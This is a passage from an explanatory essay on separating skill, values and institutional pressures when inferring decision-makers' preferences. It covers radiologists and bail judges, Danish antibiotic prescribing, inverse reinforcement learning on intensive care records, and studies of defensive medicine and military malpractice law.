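The model explains why weaker radiologists diagnose more. A radiologist who fears missing a case and knows her readings are unreliable will treat more patients. The table applies the model's formula to two radiologists with the same ratio, in a population where 5.1% of patients have pneumonia, as Chan and colleagues estimate.

| | Less skilled | More skilled |
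|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reading and illness | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| True cost ratio | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| Patients diagnosed | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Patients missed | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Ratio inferred from the diagnosis rate if both have average skill | 7.5 | 5.2 |

An analyst who assumed equal skill would conclude that the first radiologist cares much more about missed pneumonia than the second. This false difference is about as large as the real difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

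In a simulation, giving every radiologist the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates, which patients would notice more, by 78%. Giving them all the same cost ratio reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on the variation in miss rates.

Imposing one threshold on all radiologists, an obvious response to varying diagnosis rates, made matters worse in the simulations. It prevented some needless diagnoses but led to more misses, which do more harm. Having radiologists read in pairs closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. That is an upper bound, since it assumes that two colleagues never make the same mistake for the same reason.

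### What the ratio of 6.71 contains

A ratio of 6.71 corresponds to a decision threshold of 1 / (1 + 6.71), or about 13%. At the 10th and 90th percentiles of the ratio, the thresholds are about 15% and 11%.

The ratio is less secure than the finding about misses, which requires only comparable patients and a count of who came back. The ratio also depends on the assumed bell shape, because the data don't include false positives. After a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia. The ratio also doesn't describe a radiologist acting alone, since the emergency doctor who ordered the X-ray shares in the diagnosis.

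Chan and colleagues state that what they call preferences may include outside incentives, and malpractice liability is an obvious one. Veterans can sue over negligent treatment, but under the Federal Tort Claims Act the defendant is the United States, not the doctor it employs. A radiologist at a veterans' hospital therefore has little reason to fear a ruinous judgment. She may still fear the inquiry that follows a claim, and a payout can lead to an entry under her name in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals consult when they hire. Fear of lawsuits therefore probably contributes less to the ratio of 6.71 than it would in a private hospital, though the study doesn't measure how much less. A difference between 6.71 and a ratio for embolism couldn't be attributed to the law either, because the diseases and their treatments carry different risks.

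Chan and colleagues separate skill from the other influences on a radiologist's diagnostic threshold, but their estimate of her preferences can still reflect mistaken beliefs, because the model assumes that she knows how skilled she is. Suppose a radiologist has a skill of 0.93 but believes it is 0.85. She sets the threshold that would suit a less accurate reader, and so diagnoses more patients than she would if she knew her true skill. If she considers a missed case 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, the model's estimate will be about 10.3. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, in their framework, her underconfidence is equivalent to a stronger aversion to missing pneumonia.

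### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

The missing false positives are a case of *selective labels*, where outcomes are recorded only for cases decided one way. The problem is starker in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The court can learn whether the defendant would come back only if the judge releases him.

Detained defendants may differ from released ones in ways that the judge saw in the courtroom but the files don't record. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and criminal record, and the judge detains one because he told her he was leaving the state. An analyst who assumes he would have behaved like the released man will underestimate the risk she was responding to, and might conclude that she was harsh when she was acting on information the analyst didn't have.

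*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared New York City judges' decisions with those of an algorithm trained to predict defendants' behaviour. It concluded that the judges respond to noise as if it were signal, which is a failure of skill or belief rather than of values. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper also found that when more lenient judges release additional defendants, crime rises by about as much as if those judges had picked the extra defendants at random.

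"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" warns that comparing judges with an algorithm can produce *omitted payoffs bias*, because the algorithm may predict one outcome while the judge bases her decision on another. New York asked judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. A judge might still be more lenient with a teenager, or harsher with someone charged with a violent crime. If she were assessed only on failures to appear, she would seem to predict poorly, although she might be predicting well and pursuing another goal.

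### A test for mistaken predictions

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a formal test to address this difficulty. The test checks whether any combination of values and private information could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate beliefs about risk. If no combination does, the judge must be making systematic mistakes.

Without further assumptions, the answer is always yes. If her values can depend on every detail in the file, the analyst can give each kind of defendant a separate threshold that fits her decisions. And if nothing limits how the detained defendants might have behaved, the analyst can suppose that she foresaw every failure to appear and detained exactly the right people. The test therefore has to restrict both what her values can depend on and how the detained defendants might have behaved.

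Rambachan's first assumption concerns the judge's values. How bad she considers a wrong release or a needless detention may depend on a few of the defendant's characteristics, such as race and age, but everything else in the file affects only her estimate of the risk. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because no record of her decisions could establish it. It implies that she applies a single risk threshold to all defendants of the same race and age group, releasing only those she estimates to be at or below it and detaining only those at or above it. If her beliefs are accurate, no set of defendants she released from that group can miss court more often than a set she detained from it would have.

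The second restriction limits what the missing outcomes could be, and it comes from how courts assign cases. In New York, judges rotate, so assignment is close to random within a given courtroom and shift. Suppose a lenient judge receives 100 defendants with similar, fairly harmless records and releases 95, of whom 5 fail to appear. Even if all 5 he detained would also have failed, the total is at most 10. A stricter judge receives 100 defendants of the same kind and releases 70, of whom 3 fail. At most 7 of the 30 she detained, or 23%, would have failed. Suppose she also released defendants of the same race and age with much worse records, and 40% of them failed to appear. She has then detained safer people while releasing riskier ones, which no courtroom impression or consistent set of values can justify.

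Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. They started with all arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013, about 1.46 million cases, of which 758,027 led to a release decision. They tested the 25 busiest judges, each of whom decided at least 5,000 cases in the final sample. Since few defendants have identical files, they trained a model on other judges' releases, used it to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, and looked for misrankings between the bands.

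How many judges failed depends on what the researchers allowed them to value:

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's values | Judges who fail the test | After correction for multiple testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

Some of the 25 judges would fail the test by chance, so the results need a correction. After the correction, between five and eight judges still fail, meaning that the permitted values and accurate beliefs together cannot explain their decisions. This is a minimum because the test allows for any private information the judges might have had, so a judge who passes may still be making mistakes.

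Where the estimates were informative, judges underreacted to risk, treating defendants with very low and very high predicted risk as more alike than they were. The largest misrankings all involved the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and most were in cases with black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle bands, every judge passed. Omitted payoffs do not seem to explain the result, because at least 64% of the judges still failed when the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates.

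The test can show that a judge does not have both accurate beliefs and the assumed values, but it cannot show which assumption is wrong. Suppose a judge predicts risk perfectly but detains low-risk defendants with a particular old conviction because she fears the newspaper coverage if she releases them. The test assumes that prior convictions affect only her view of the risk, so it would count her response to this institutional pressure as a mistaken prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig raise a similar concern about family circumstances, which judges may learn about in the courtroom but which do not appear in the data. They repeat the test under several assumptions to guard against this problem, though none of these covers every reason a judge might have. Their evidence also predates New York's substantial changes to its bail rules in 2019.

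Even proof that judges make mistakes does not justify ignoring their values. Rambachan simulated replacing decisions by judges who had failed the test with those of a statistical rule. When the rule decided only the cases at the extremes of risk, it did at least as well as the judges. When it made all of their decisions, the outcome depended on how society weighs a missed court date against a needless detention. For some weightings, the worst-case result was up to 25% worse than under the judges.

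### Antibiotics prescribed before the test result

Danish general practice offers a cleaner setting. When a patient has symptoms of a urinary tract infection, the doctor may send a urine sample to a hospital laboratory that can reliably determine whether bacteria are the cause. The doctor has to decide on antibiotics at once, but the result takes about three days. Because the result is recorded whether or not the doctor prescribes antibiotics, the selective-labels problem doesn't arise among patients who were tested.

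*Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023) studied 36,972 such consultations in 175 clinics. Doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 39% of them, close to the share of samples that contained bacteria. But for a large share of patients the prescription did not match the laboratory result, so many people took antibiotics they did not need while others with an infection went without. An analyst who compared only the totals would miss these mismatches and think the doctors were judging well.

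Ribers and Ullrich's model follows Chan and colleagues' approach and adds a machine-learning prediction of infection based on each patient's medical and personal history. In the model, a doctor combines that kind of background knowledge with what she learns in the consultation. She then weighs the patient's discomfort over the next few days against how much another prescription would add to antibiotic resistance, which almost entirely harms other people. Ribers and Ullrich found that clinics differed considerably both in skill and in how they made this trade-off. Skill was higher in clinics that did more testing on the spot, and lower among older doctors. Among the veterans' radiologists, the older ones were more skilled, so age can't replace a direct measure of skill.

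Separating preferences from skill changes what a policymaker should expect from an AI tool. Ribers and Ullrich simulated a rule that prescribed antibiotics whenever the predicted risk of infection passed a fixed threshold. The rule cut prescriptions by 8.9% and needless prescriptions by 22.7%. Part of the improvement came from the threshold, which gave more weight to antibiotic resistance than the doctors did. When the simulated doctors received the same predictions and kept their own priorities, their prescribing became more accurate, but achieving the reduction policymakers wanted also required incentives.

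Danish general practitioners earn nothing by prescribing, so a direct financial motive is unlikely to explain their priorities. Other pressures might, such as a full waiting room or a patient who expects a prescription. The estimated trade-off would reflect these pressures, just as the radiologists' ratio reflects fear of an inquiry. An AI system built to pursue the doctors' inferred reward would recognise infections better than they do, but its prescribing would still reflect whatever else had shaped theirs.

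## What has been recovered from intensive care records

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to real institutional records mainly in intensive care. Monitors there record heart rate and blood pressure around the clock, laboratories add blood test results, and staff log every drug and ventilator change, so analysts get long sequences of states and actions. The main studies draw on MIMIC, a research database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version covers 2001 to 2012 and its fourth, as used here, 2008 to 2019.

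The rewards inferred from the hospital's intensive care records consist of blood pressure, temperature, oxygen and similar measurements. The researchers gave their programs almost nothing else to build a reward from, so these rewards don't show that the hospital's doctors think about little except their patients' health.

### Taking a patient off the ventilator

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. Long use raises costs and the risk of complications, but a doctor who removes the tube too early may have to put it back. Doctors also choose how much sedative to give while the tube is in.

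Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, inferred a reward from doctors' decisions. They excluded patients who spent less than a day on the ventilator or died in hospital, and analysed 707 admissions in which doctors used the sedative propofol. Thirteen variables, including age, weight, heart rate, blood acidity and the ventilator's settings, described the patient every ten minutes. The doctor had eight possible actions, each combining ventilator on or off with one of four levels of propofol.

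Yu and colleagues chose seven things doctors might care about, drawing on earlier work and on guidelines from a hospital in Pennsylvania, and made each one a term in the reward. They then used Bayesian IRL to find the weights on these terms that make the recorded choices most probable under a softmax rule.

| Term in the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within set limits | 0.26 |
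| Sudden changes in those signs (penalty) | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it with oxygen measures outside set limits (penalty) | 0.08 |
| Each further hour on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Putting the patient back on it (penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. The second conclusion is doubtful because they describe the ventilator term as a penalty, but their published formula adds it to the reward instead of subtracting it. As printed, the term with the largest of the seven weights rewards the doctor for keeping the patient on the ventilator.

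On 141 admissions held back for testing, the inferred reward predicted the doctor's combined action 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a reward with seven equal weights. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, take this as a sign that very different weights can produce much the same behaviour. They suspect that the reward's terms overlap, since removing the tube too early upsets the vital signs and then adds hours on the ventilator. A penalty for each hour on the ventilator and a bonus for each hour off it also encourage the same decision, much as the bed-day cost and the transfer bonus did.

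The match was 99.7% for the ventilator alone. Riachi and colleagues find this unsurprising because doctors rarely change the setting. If a patient comes off the ventilator after three days, a rule that always repeats the previous action is right 431 times out of 432.

Yu and colleagues labelled a sedation case "expert" if the patient needed a breathing tube only once and passed the breathing tests. Oddly, the inferred reward matched only 44.5% of sedation decisions in those cases, compared with 63.4% in cases where the patient needed the tube more than once, which the researchers considered worse results. A reward with equal weights gave almost the same two figures, which suggests that the gap has little to do with what the doctors valued.

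### Rewards that a doctor can inspect

If predicting actions reveals so little about the reward, researchers can instead write the reward in a form that clinicians can check. Several have tried this for low blood pressure, which doctors treat with fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). No single strategy is standard.

*Interpretable batch IRL to extract clinician goals in ICU hypotension management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) represents the reward as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. The tree could use only five features because the number of combinations grows so fast. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tree matched 64% of doctors' actions, compared with 71% for a neural network.

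Chang and colleagues wanted a readable reward with more features. They used 9,404 intensive care stays, divided into two-hour steps, with fluids and vasopressors each at one of four levels. Their reward adds up 29 curves, one for each bedside or laboratory measurement, so a doctor can look at the curve for blood pressure by itself. The reward rates the patient's predicted condition two hours after a treatment, because doctors choose treatments for their effects. To learn the curves, one program proposes treatments and a second is trained to distinguish the results from the hospital's records. The second program's scores supply the reward.

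Many of the reward curves look sensible. The reward rises once mean arterial pressure passes 65 mmHg and falls after 100 mmHg, which matches a reward that clinicians designed for an earlier study. It also falls sharply when the patient's air contains more than 50% oxygen, a level doctors usually avoid because too much oxygen is toxic.

When Chang and colleagues replaced the curves with straight lines, the reward rose as systolic blood pressure fell, even though the doctors were treating low blood pressure. It also rose as patients became less conscious. Yet the two versions matched the doctors' actions about equally often, 74.8% of the time with straight lines and 74.7% with curves. A straight line cannot represent a middle value as best, and the researchers believe the model compensates by reversing the signs of related measurements.

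Most of that accuracy came from a penalty rather than from the reward. Early in training, the treatment program was penalised for departing from a direct copy of the doctors' behaviour. Without the penalty, the match fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. The finished programs also treated patients differently from the doctors. The linear version gave fluids but not vasopressors, and the nonlinear version gave higher doses than the doctors did.

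Chang and colleagues therefore judged the reward by comparing its curves with clinical guidelines. This is a reasonable test of whether the reward is medically sound, but a poor one for finding institutional pressure. The curved reward was high at a systolic blood pressure of about 200, which they attributed to the type of model they had used. They are probably right, but the curve would also have looked wrong if doctors had departed from the guidelines to protect themselves or to free a bed, and the method could not have distinguished between the two causes.

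*Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Jarrett and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of rewarding predicted outcomes and applied it to 6,631 patients given antibiotics in intensive care. The method estimates how a patient would respond to each possible action, then infers how much weight doctors gave to each effect. Lowering the patient's temperature had the largest weight, followed by the effect on white blood cell count. Both measurements are signs of infection, and the result agrees with medical guidelines. The method matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for the alternatives. The inferred reward is linear, though, so it keeps growing as the temperature falls below normal.

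Nobody knows the true weights that real doctors give to different outcomes, so Bica and colleagues tested their method on an artificial doctor. They gave it a weight of 0.3 for shrinking a tumour and 0.7 for avoiding side effects, and the method recovered these weights better than its competitors over ten runs. But the artificial doctor wasn't influenced by a full ward or fear of a lawsuit, so the test can't show how the method would perform on a doctor who was. Bica and colleagues offer the weights as a description of how doctors effectively behave, without claiming that doctors reason this way.

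### Discarding the patients treated unusually

All these methods treat the doctors' decisions as close to ideal. Riachi and colleagues object that this undermines the aim of finding treatments better than current ones. An analyst could keep only the patients who did well, but that would leave mostly milder cases.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) filtered by the doctors' choices instead. They used records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They described patients with low blood pressure by 14 measurements and patients with sepsis by five: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and the percentage of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A clustering program sorted each set of records into 200 states. The actions were the main treatments for each condition,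 such as vasopressors, antibiotics and ventilation, or no treatment.

Their procedure has three stages:

1. Maximum-entropy IRL infers a reward between −1 and 1 for each state from all the patients.
2. For every decision, a program compares the expected reward of the next state under the doctor's action with the figure under the best available action. It averages these shortfalls over the patient's stay and removes the half of the patients with the largest averages.
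3. Maximum-entropy IRL runs again on the remaining half.

The second stage looks only one step ahead. A treatment that makes a patient briefly worse and then much better counts as a mistake.

Bovenzi and colleagues call the removed decisions suboptimal, but the patients they removed were not significantly more or less likely to have died in hospital. They reply, fairly, that death is only one outcome and a crude one. They also found that patients with large shortfalls tended to finish in states with low rewards, but this is weaker support than it seems because the same procedure produced the rewards.

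They then asked which patients would gain most from treatment according to the consensus. Among those with low blood pressure, Black patients would gain more than white patients, people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more than those on Medicare, and single people more than married, divorced or widowed ones. Among sepsis patients, the gains did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's introduction reports the racial difference among the sepsis patients, but its results and discussion report it among those with low blood pressure.

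The racial difference is 0.0098 on a scale from −1 to 1, based on 349 Black patients and 3,843 white patients. It may still reflect unequal care, as one would expect from other research. But a "gain" here is a rise in the inferred reward, which is an improvement in health only if the consensus is good for patients. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that married patients may do better because someone at the bedside speaks up for them. If so, doctors were responding to something the model does not include.

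Pruning can remove a careless doctor's decisions, but it leaves the effect of any pressure that the doctors share. Suppose ten emergency doctors decide whether to scan for an embolism. Eight have the earlier doctor's ratio of 49, with 20 for harm to the patient and 29 for fear of a lawsuit and of blame. The ninth has the same concern for patients but no fear, so her ratio is 20. The tenth scans almost everyone and has a ratio of 99. Pruning towards the consensus removes the last two and leaves a ratio of 49, which still includes the 29 for fear. It also removes the only doctor whose choices reflected her patients' health alone.

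The same filter may discard evidence of the pressures on doctors. If doctors discharge patients early on the few nights when the unit is full, those decisions depart from the consensus, and a program may remove them as errors. An analyst would need those nights to measure the effect of a full unit. Pruning can also remove a decision that departed from the usual treatment because the doctor noticed something that wasn't recorded.

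Bovenzi and colleagues recognise that their method assumes a clear consensus, and that a poor first model could prune the wrong patients. They also address partial identifiability, arguing that the rewards inferred before and after pruning cannot be versions of the same one because pruning changed the recommended treatments. This is correct, but many other rewards would fit the records left after pruning equally well.

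### Sepsis patients on pure oxygen

In the sepsis results, the 25 states with the highest rewards have an average inspired oxygen of 97% before pruning and 100% after it, compared with 21% in room air. Taken literally, these rewards imply that doctors consider it ideal for a septic patient to be breathing pure oxygen. The reward that Chang and colleagues inferred for low blood pressure falls steeply long before that point.

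The 25 lowest-reward sepsis states also have high oxygen, at 91% before pruning and 94% after, so oxygen barely separates the best states from the worst. The published averages and standard deviations are what one would get if every state in both groups had an oxygen level of exactly 100% or exactly 21%. One of the best states and three of the worst would be at 21% before pruning, and none of the best and two of the worst after pruning.

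Each state is a cluster of many measurements, so real averages ought to fall between those extremes. They do in the low-blood-pressure records from the same hospital, at about 49% in the best states and 55% in the worst. The most likely explanation is therefore an error in preparing the sepsis data. For example, if staff enter 40% oxygen as "40", a program written for fractions may reduce it to the maximum of 1, which means 100%. Bovenzi and colleagues also filled gaps with the patient's last known measurement or, if there was none yet, with a "normal" value, which for inspired oxygen could well be 21%.

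Even with clean data, a state with a high reward may not be one that doctors want. Maximum-entropy IRL raises a state's reward when patients appear in it more often than the model predicts. This can happen because doctors steered them there, because they arrived very ill, or because the model poorly predicts how illness develops.

Low rewards have the same problem. In the low-blood-pressure results before pruning, the 25 worst states have an average breathing rate of 38 a minute, with a standard deviation of 56. At least one of those states must average more than 100 breaths a minute, which is almost certainly a recording error. Bovenzi and colleagues had removed extreme values because the method kept responding to unreasonable states, but some evidently remained. To some extent, this reward measures how typical a state is in the hospital's records.

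### What the programs never saw

| Study | Records | What the reward can count |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 707 admissions | Vital signs, oxygen measures, time on and off the ventilator |
| Chang and colleagues | 9,404 stays | 29 bedside and laboratory measurements |
| Bica and colleagues | 6,631 patients | Predicted effects of treatment on the patient's measurements |
| Bovenzi and colleagues | 4,488 and 6,224 patients | 200 states built from 14 or five measurements |

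None of these rewards has a term for free beds, nurses on duty, the price of a treatment or the risk of a lawsuit. The closest is the penalty for ventilator hours in the reward that Yu and colleagues wrote. Chang and colleagues recorded whether a patient was in the surgical unit and whether the admission was an emergency, but they left both out of the reward and used them only to predict treatments and their effects. Bovenzi and colleagues used insurance and marital status only to compare patients afterwards.

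The MIMIC database shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount to protect privacy, so researchers cannot count how many patients were in the unit on a given night. It keeps the hour of the day, which could serve as a rough guide to staffing.

Yu and colleagues came close to identifying the problem. Their first method compared the average features of the doctors' treatment with those of the program's, and it did not converge. They attributed this to features tied to the length of stay and the number of intubations, which depend partly on how short of beds the intensive care unit is. They then changed the method but did not add bed shortage to the model.

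A pressure that the reward function has no term for can still distort the clinical weights, as the shortage of scan slots did. In a unit that is always full, the inferred penalty for an hour on the ventilator would include other patients' need for the bed, but it would look like a judgement about the patient's lungs.

The form of the reward makes this worse. Bovenzi and colleagues define it on the patient's state, and Chang and colleagues and Bica and colleagues define it on the patient's predicted condition, so in all three studies a treatment has value only through its effect on the patient's measurements. But a doctor may avoid a treatment because it would occupy a nurse for an hour, or order one because omitting it would look bad in court. A reward of this form can represent such a choice only as a preference for the measurements that follow.

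Predicting the effects of treatment can also introduce error. Both Bica and colleagues and Chang and colleagues assume no hidden confounders, meaning the data include everything that influences both the treatment and the patient's response. Staffing could easily break this assumption. If a shortage of nurses leads doctors to sedate patients more heavily and also slows recovery, the model will wrongly attribute some of the delay to the sedative. Doctors who keep using it will then seem to care less about recovery than they do.

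There may also be no single set of weights to find. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study published in March 2026, lists among the requirements of IRL that clinicians' behaviour reflects a coherent reward. But an intensive care record combines the decisions of many doctors over many shifts. Riachi and colleagues point out that some doctors may be risk-averse and order more tests, at a higher cost, and that a learned reward might reflect such hidden preferences. They suggest inferring separate rewards for different approaches and comparing them, which would at least avoid averaging the preferences of cautious and bold doctors.

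### Writing cost into the reward

Some researchers write cost into the reward themselves. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Cheng and colleagues trained a program to order blood tests for patients with sepsis or kidney failure. The reward had four parts: the patient's organ function, whether a test led to treatment, how informative the result was, and the price of the test. Cheng and colleagues then adjusted the priority of each part until the program ordered about as many tests as the hospital's doctors did. The price is explicit in this reward, but the adjustment makes the program reproduce the doctors' habits, so if they ordered extra tests to protect themselves, the program learned to order about as many.

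Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had a language model write rewards for three tasks in intensive care: treating sepsis, setting ventilators and choosing the intensity of dialysis. The rewards favour stable measurements, give less weight to old ones, and penalise intense treatment for its burden on the patient, not its price. They also shrink with time to discourage needlessly long stays, though a shorter stay also frees a bed. These terms aren't evidence of what doctors value, because nobody inferred them from doctors' choices. However, a hospital that disagrees with the time penalty can find it in the code and remove it.

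Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, bring in institutional facts by dividing patients with sepsis into groups. They set out to train a program on the treatment of one group, apply it to another, and measure how far the second group's actual treatment differs from what the program would have done. Their data cover 9,306 intensive care stays in MIMIC and 54,594 patients from a network of 12 New England hospitals. For the network, they also collected each patient's insurance and year of admission. The year shows which national guidelines were in force.

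This design could show whether new guidelines changed what doctors did, since a change of guidelines is a change of regime. Differences by insurance are harder to interpret, because Medicare patients are mostly older than Medicaid patients and may need different care. Neither comparison isolates the effect of lawsuits, staffing or doctors' pay, which economists have studied by other means.

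## Liability, payment and workload in doctors' decisions

Economists measure the effects of lawsuits, pay and workload by finding a place where one of these pressures changed while the patients stayed much the same, then estimating how much the doctors' choices changed. An analyst needs these estimates before inferring a hospital's values from its records.

### Doing too much and avoiding risk

*Defensive medicine* is care that departs from a doctor's normal practice to reduce the risk of legal trouble. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* distinguishes *assurance* practices, in which doctors over-investigate low-risk patients, from *avoidance* practices, in which they avoid treating high-risk patients.

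The two patterns can move the implied cost ratio in opposite directions. Assurance lowers the threshold for acting, as it did for the doctor who feared a lawsuit over a missed embolism. When a surgeon refuses to operate on a frail patient, fear of a lawsuit over the operation raises the cost of acting, and so raises his threshold. An analyst therefore can't correct for liability by always lowering the ratio.

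Avoidance is also harder to find in a decision record. In the survey *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, 7% of doctors reported that fear of lawsuits had led them to stop practising or to give up high-risk procedures. When a surgeon has given up a dangerous operation, his record has no entries for the patients he would have refused. Those patients appear in another surgeon's files or in nobody's, and his own record shows easier cases with better results.

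In the same survey, 86% of the doctors said that the rise in lawsuits kept them from giving patients the best possible treatment. Answers like these show what doctors believe or are willing to tell a researcher, and doctors have a reason to complain about lawyers. To measure how liability affects their decisions, researchers have to compare how doctors treat patients who can sue with how they treat similar patients who can't.

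### Patients who could not sue

The US Military Health System, which insures active-duty personnel and their families, provides that comparison. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses the system's unusual rules on who can sue for negligence. Active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment by military doctors in a base hospital, but family members treated there can. At civilian hospitals, all patients can sue, including those on active duty.

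| Patient | In a base hospital | In a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependent or retiree | Can sue the United States | Can sue |

Base hospitals differ from civilian ones in many ways besides the law, so Frakes and Gruber used the second row to correct the first. Suppose active-duty patients receive 10% less care on base than off it, and dependents receive 5% less. The 5% reduction that both groups share comes from other differences between the hospitals. The remaining 5% appears only among patients who lose the right to sue, so it measures the effect of immunity.

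Frakes and Gruber had records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and focused on about 2.45 million hospital stays. Doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. Much of the change was in diagnosis. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. The tests that Frakes and Gruber counted for breathing complaints include the chest CT scan.

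Patients have some choice of hospital, which could bias the comparison if, for example, soldiers with complicated illnesses preferred civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of 15 base hospitals. A closure made patients who lived within 40 miles 23% less likely to receive their inpatient care in any military hospital, and active-duty patients who switched to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber again estimated an effect of about 5%.

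However, Frakes and Gruber report a surprisingly large effect from the closures. After a military hospital closed, treatment intensity rose 3% to 4% more for local active-duty patients than for their neighbours, but the closure moved only about 13 in every 100 active-duty patients out of military hospitals. If the right to sue added 5% to the care of those 13, the average for all 100 would rise by less than 1%. Either liability had an unusually large effect on the patients who moved, or something else changed for active-duty patients when their hospital closed. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

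The size of the effect also varies with the patients. Estimates range from 1.6% to 4.3% for illnesses that can't wait, which are the cases most like a suspected embolism and the ones where people have the least chance to choose a hospital. The estimates range from about 4% to 13% when children and people over 60 are included.

In childbirth, by contrast, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) found that immunity increased the use of caesareans and the intensity of treatment, again with no measurable harm to patients. This is what one would expect if obstetricians regard a caesarean as a legal risk in itself, and it suggests that fear of lawsuits does not always lead doctors to provide more treatment.

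The study gives two reasons for caution in applying the 5% elsewhere. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary than other American doctors, and active-duty patients are healthier than most. A third reason follows from the subtraction. A dependent who sues over care in a base hospital sues the United States, whereas a patient in a civilian hospital can usually sue the doctor. Active-duty patients and dependents both have the right to sue the doctor off base, so its effect cancels out. The 5% therefore reflects only the difference between no lawsuit and a lawsuit against the government. A doctor in private practice has more to fear from a lawsuit, so the effect on her decisions could be larger.

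### What the law allows now

Active-duty patients still cannot sue because of *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023) explains that the court did not want judges drawn into matters of military discipline. *The Feres Doctrine, Part II* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the court declined to hear an appeal by Ryan Carter, an Air National Guard member left paralysed by spinal surgery at a military hospital.

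Since 2020, though, service members have been able to ask the military for compensation. Under the regulation, eCFR's *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (2021), the patient bears the burden of proof but has no right of discovery, which lets a party to a lawsuit demand evidence from the other side. No court can review the final decision. The Department of War's *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026) reports 80 claims completed in the year to September 2024, with settlements offered in 12. Nieberg's *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims* (2026) reports that by May 2026 patients and families had filed 764 claims. The military had approved 73 of them and paid out $15 million of the $400 million that Congress set aside.

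The law that lets families sue the government also has a gap, because it excludes claims that arise abroad. *Family sues Air Force over daughter's brain injury from birth overseas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a couple whose daughter suffered a brain injury at birth on a base in Japan. They could only seek a settlement from the Air Force.

None of this affects the 2019 findings, because the records end in 2013. An analyst who repeated the study on recent records would be comparing patients who can sue with patients who can only use a weak claims process, and would have to leave out dependents treated overseas.

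### Why a small average can hide a large shift

*Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the 2019 study, stresses that liability has a limited effect on US health spending, since costs fell by only 5%. That is a fair conclusion about spending, but an inferred reward depends on the thresholds at which doctors act, and average spending is a poor measure of those. The average includes many patients whom a doctor would treat the same way whether or not they could sue, such as a soldier with a burst appendix. Tests also cost little compared with a hospital stay, so doctors can order far fewer of them without much effect on total spending.

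The 22% fall in testing is more informative, though it isn't a threshold either. Suppose emergency doctors scan everyone with at least a 2% risk of embolism, and immunity leads them to drop the 22 least risky of every 100 scans. If those 22 patients have risks spread between 2% and 4%, the threshold doubles and the implied cost ratio falls from 49 to 24, as in the earlier example of doctors immune from suit. If their risks all lie between 2% and 2.5%, the ratio falls only to 39. The same drop in testing could therefore mean that liability accounts for half of the apparent concern about missed clots or for a fifth of it. An analyst would need to know each patient's risk to tell which, and the published figures don't break down the lost tests by risk.

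Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If immunity leads to fewer scans and more caesareans, the total may hardly change even though the thresholds for both have moved a long way.

### Lawsuits that protect patients

Malpractice law exists partly to make doctors careful. A doctor who takes more trouble because a patient could sue may be doing what the patient would want, and fear of a lawsuit then brings her decision closer to the purpose of the service. Anyone who subtracts the effect of liability is assuming that it has nothing to do with that purpose.

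Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm from immunity in deaths, unplanned readmissions or patient-safety incidents. This is evidence against the idea that lawsuits were preventing a great deal of negligence in military hospitals, but it is much weaker evidence about the borderline patients who determine where a threshold lies.

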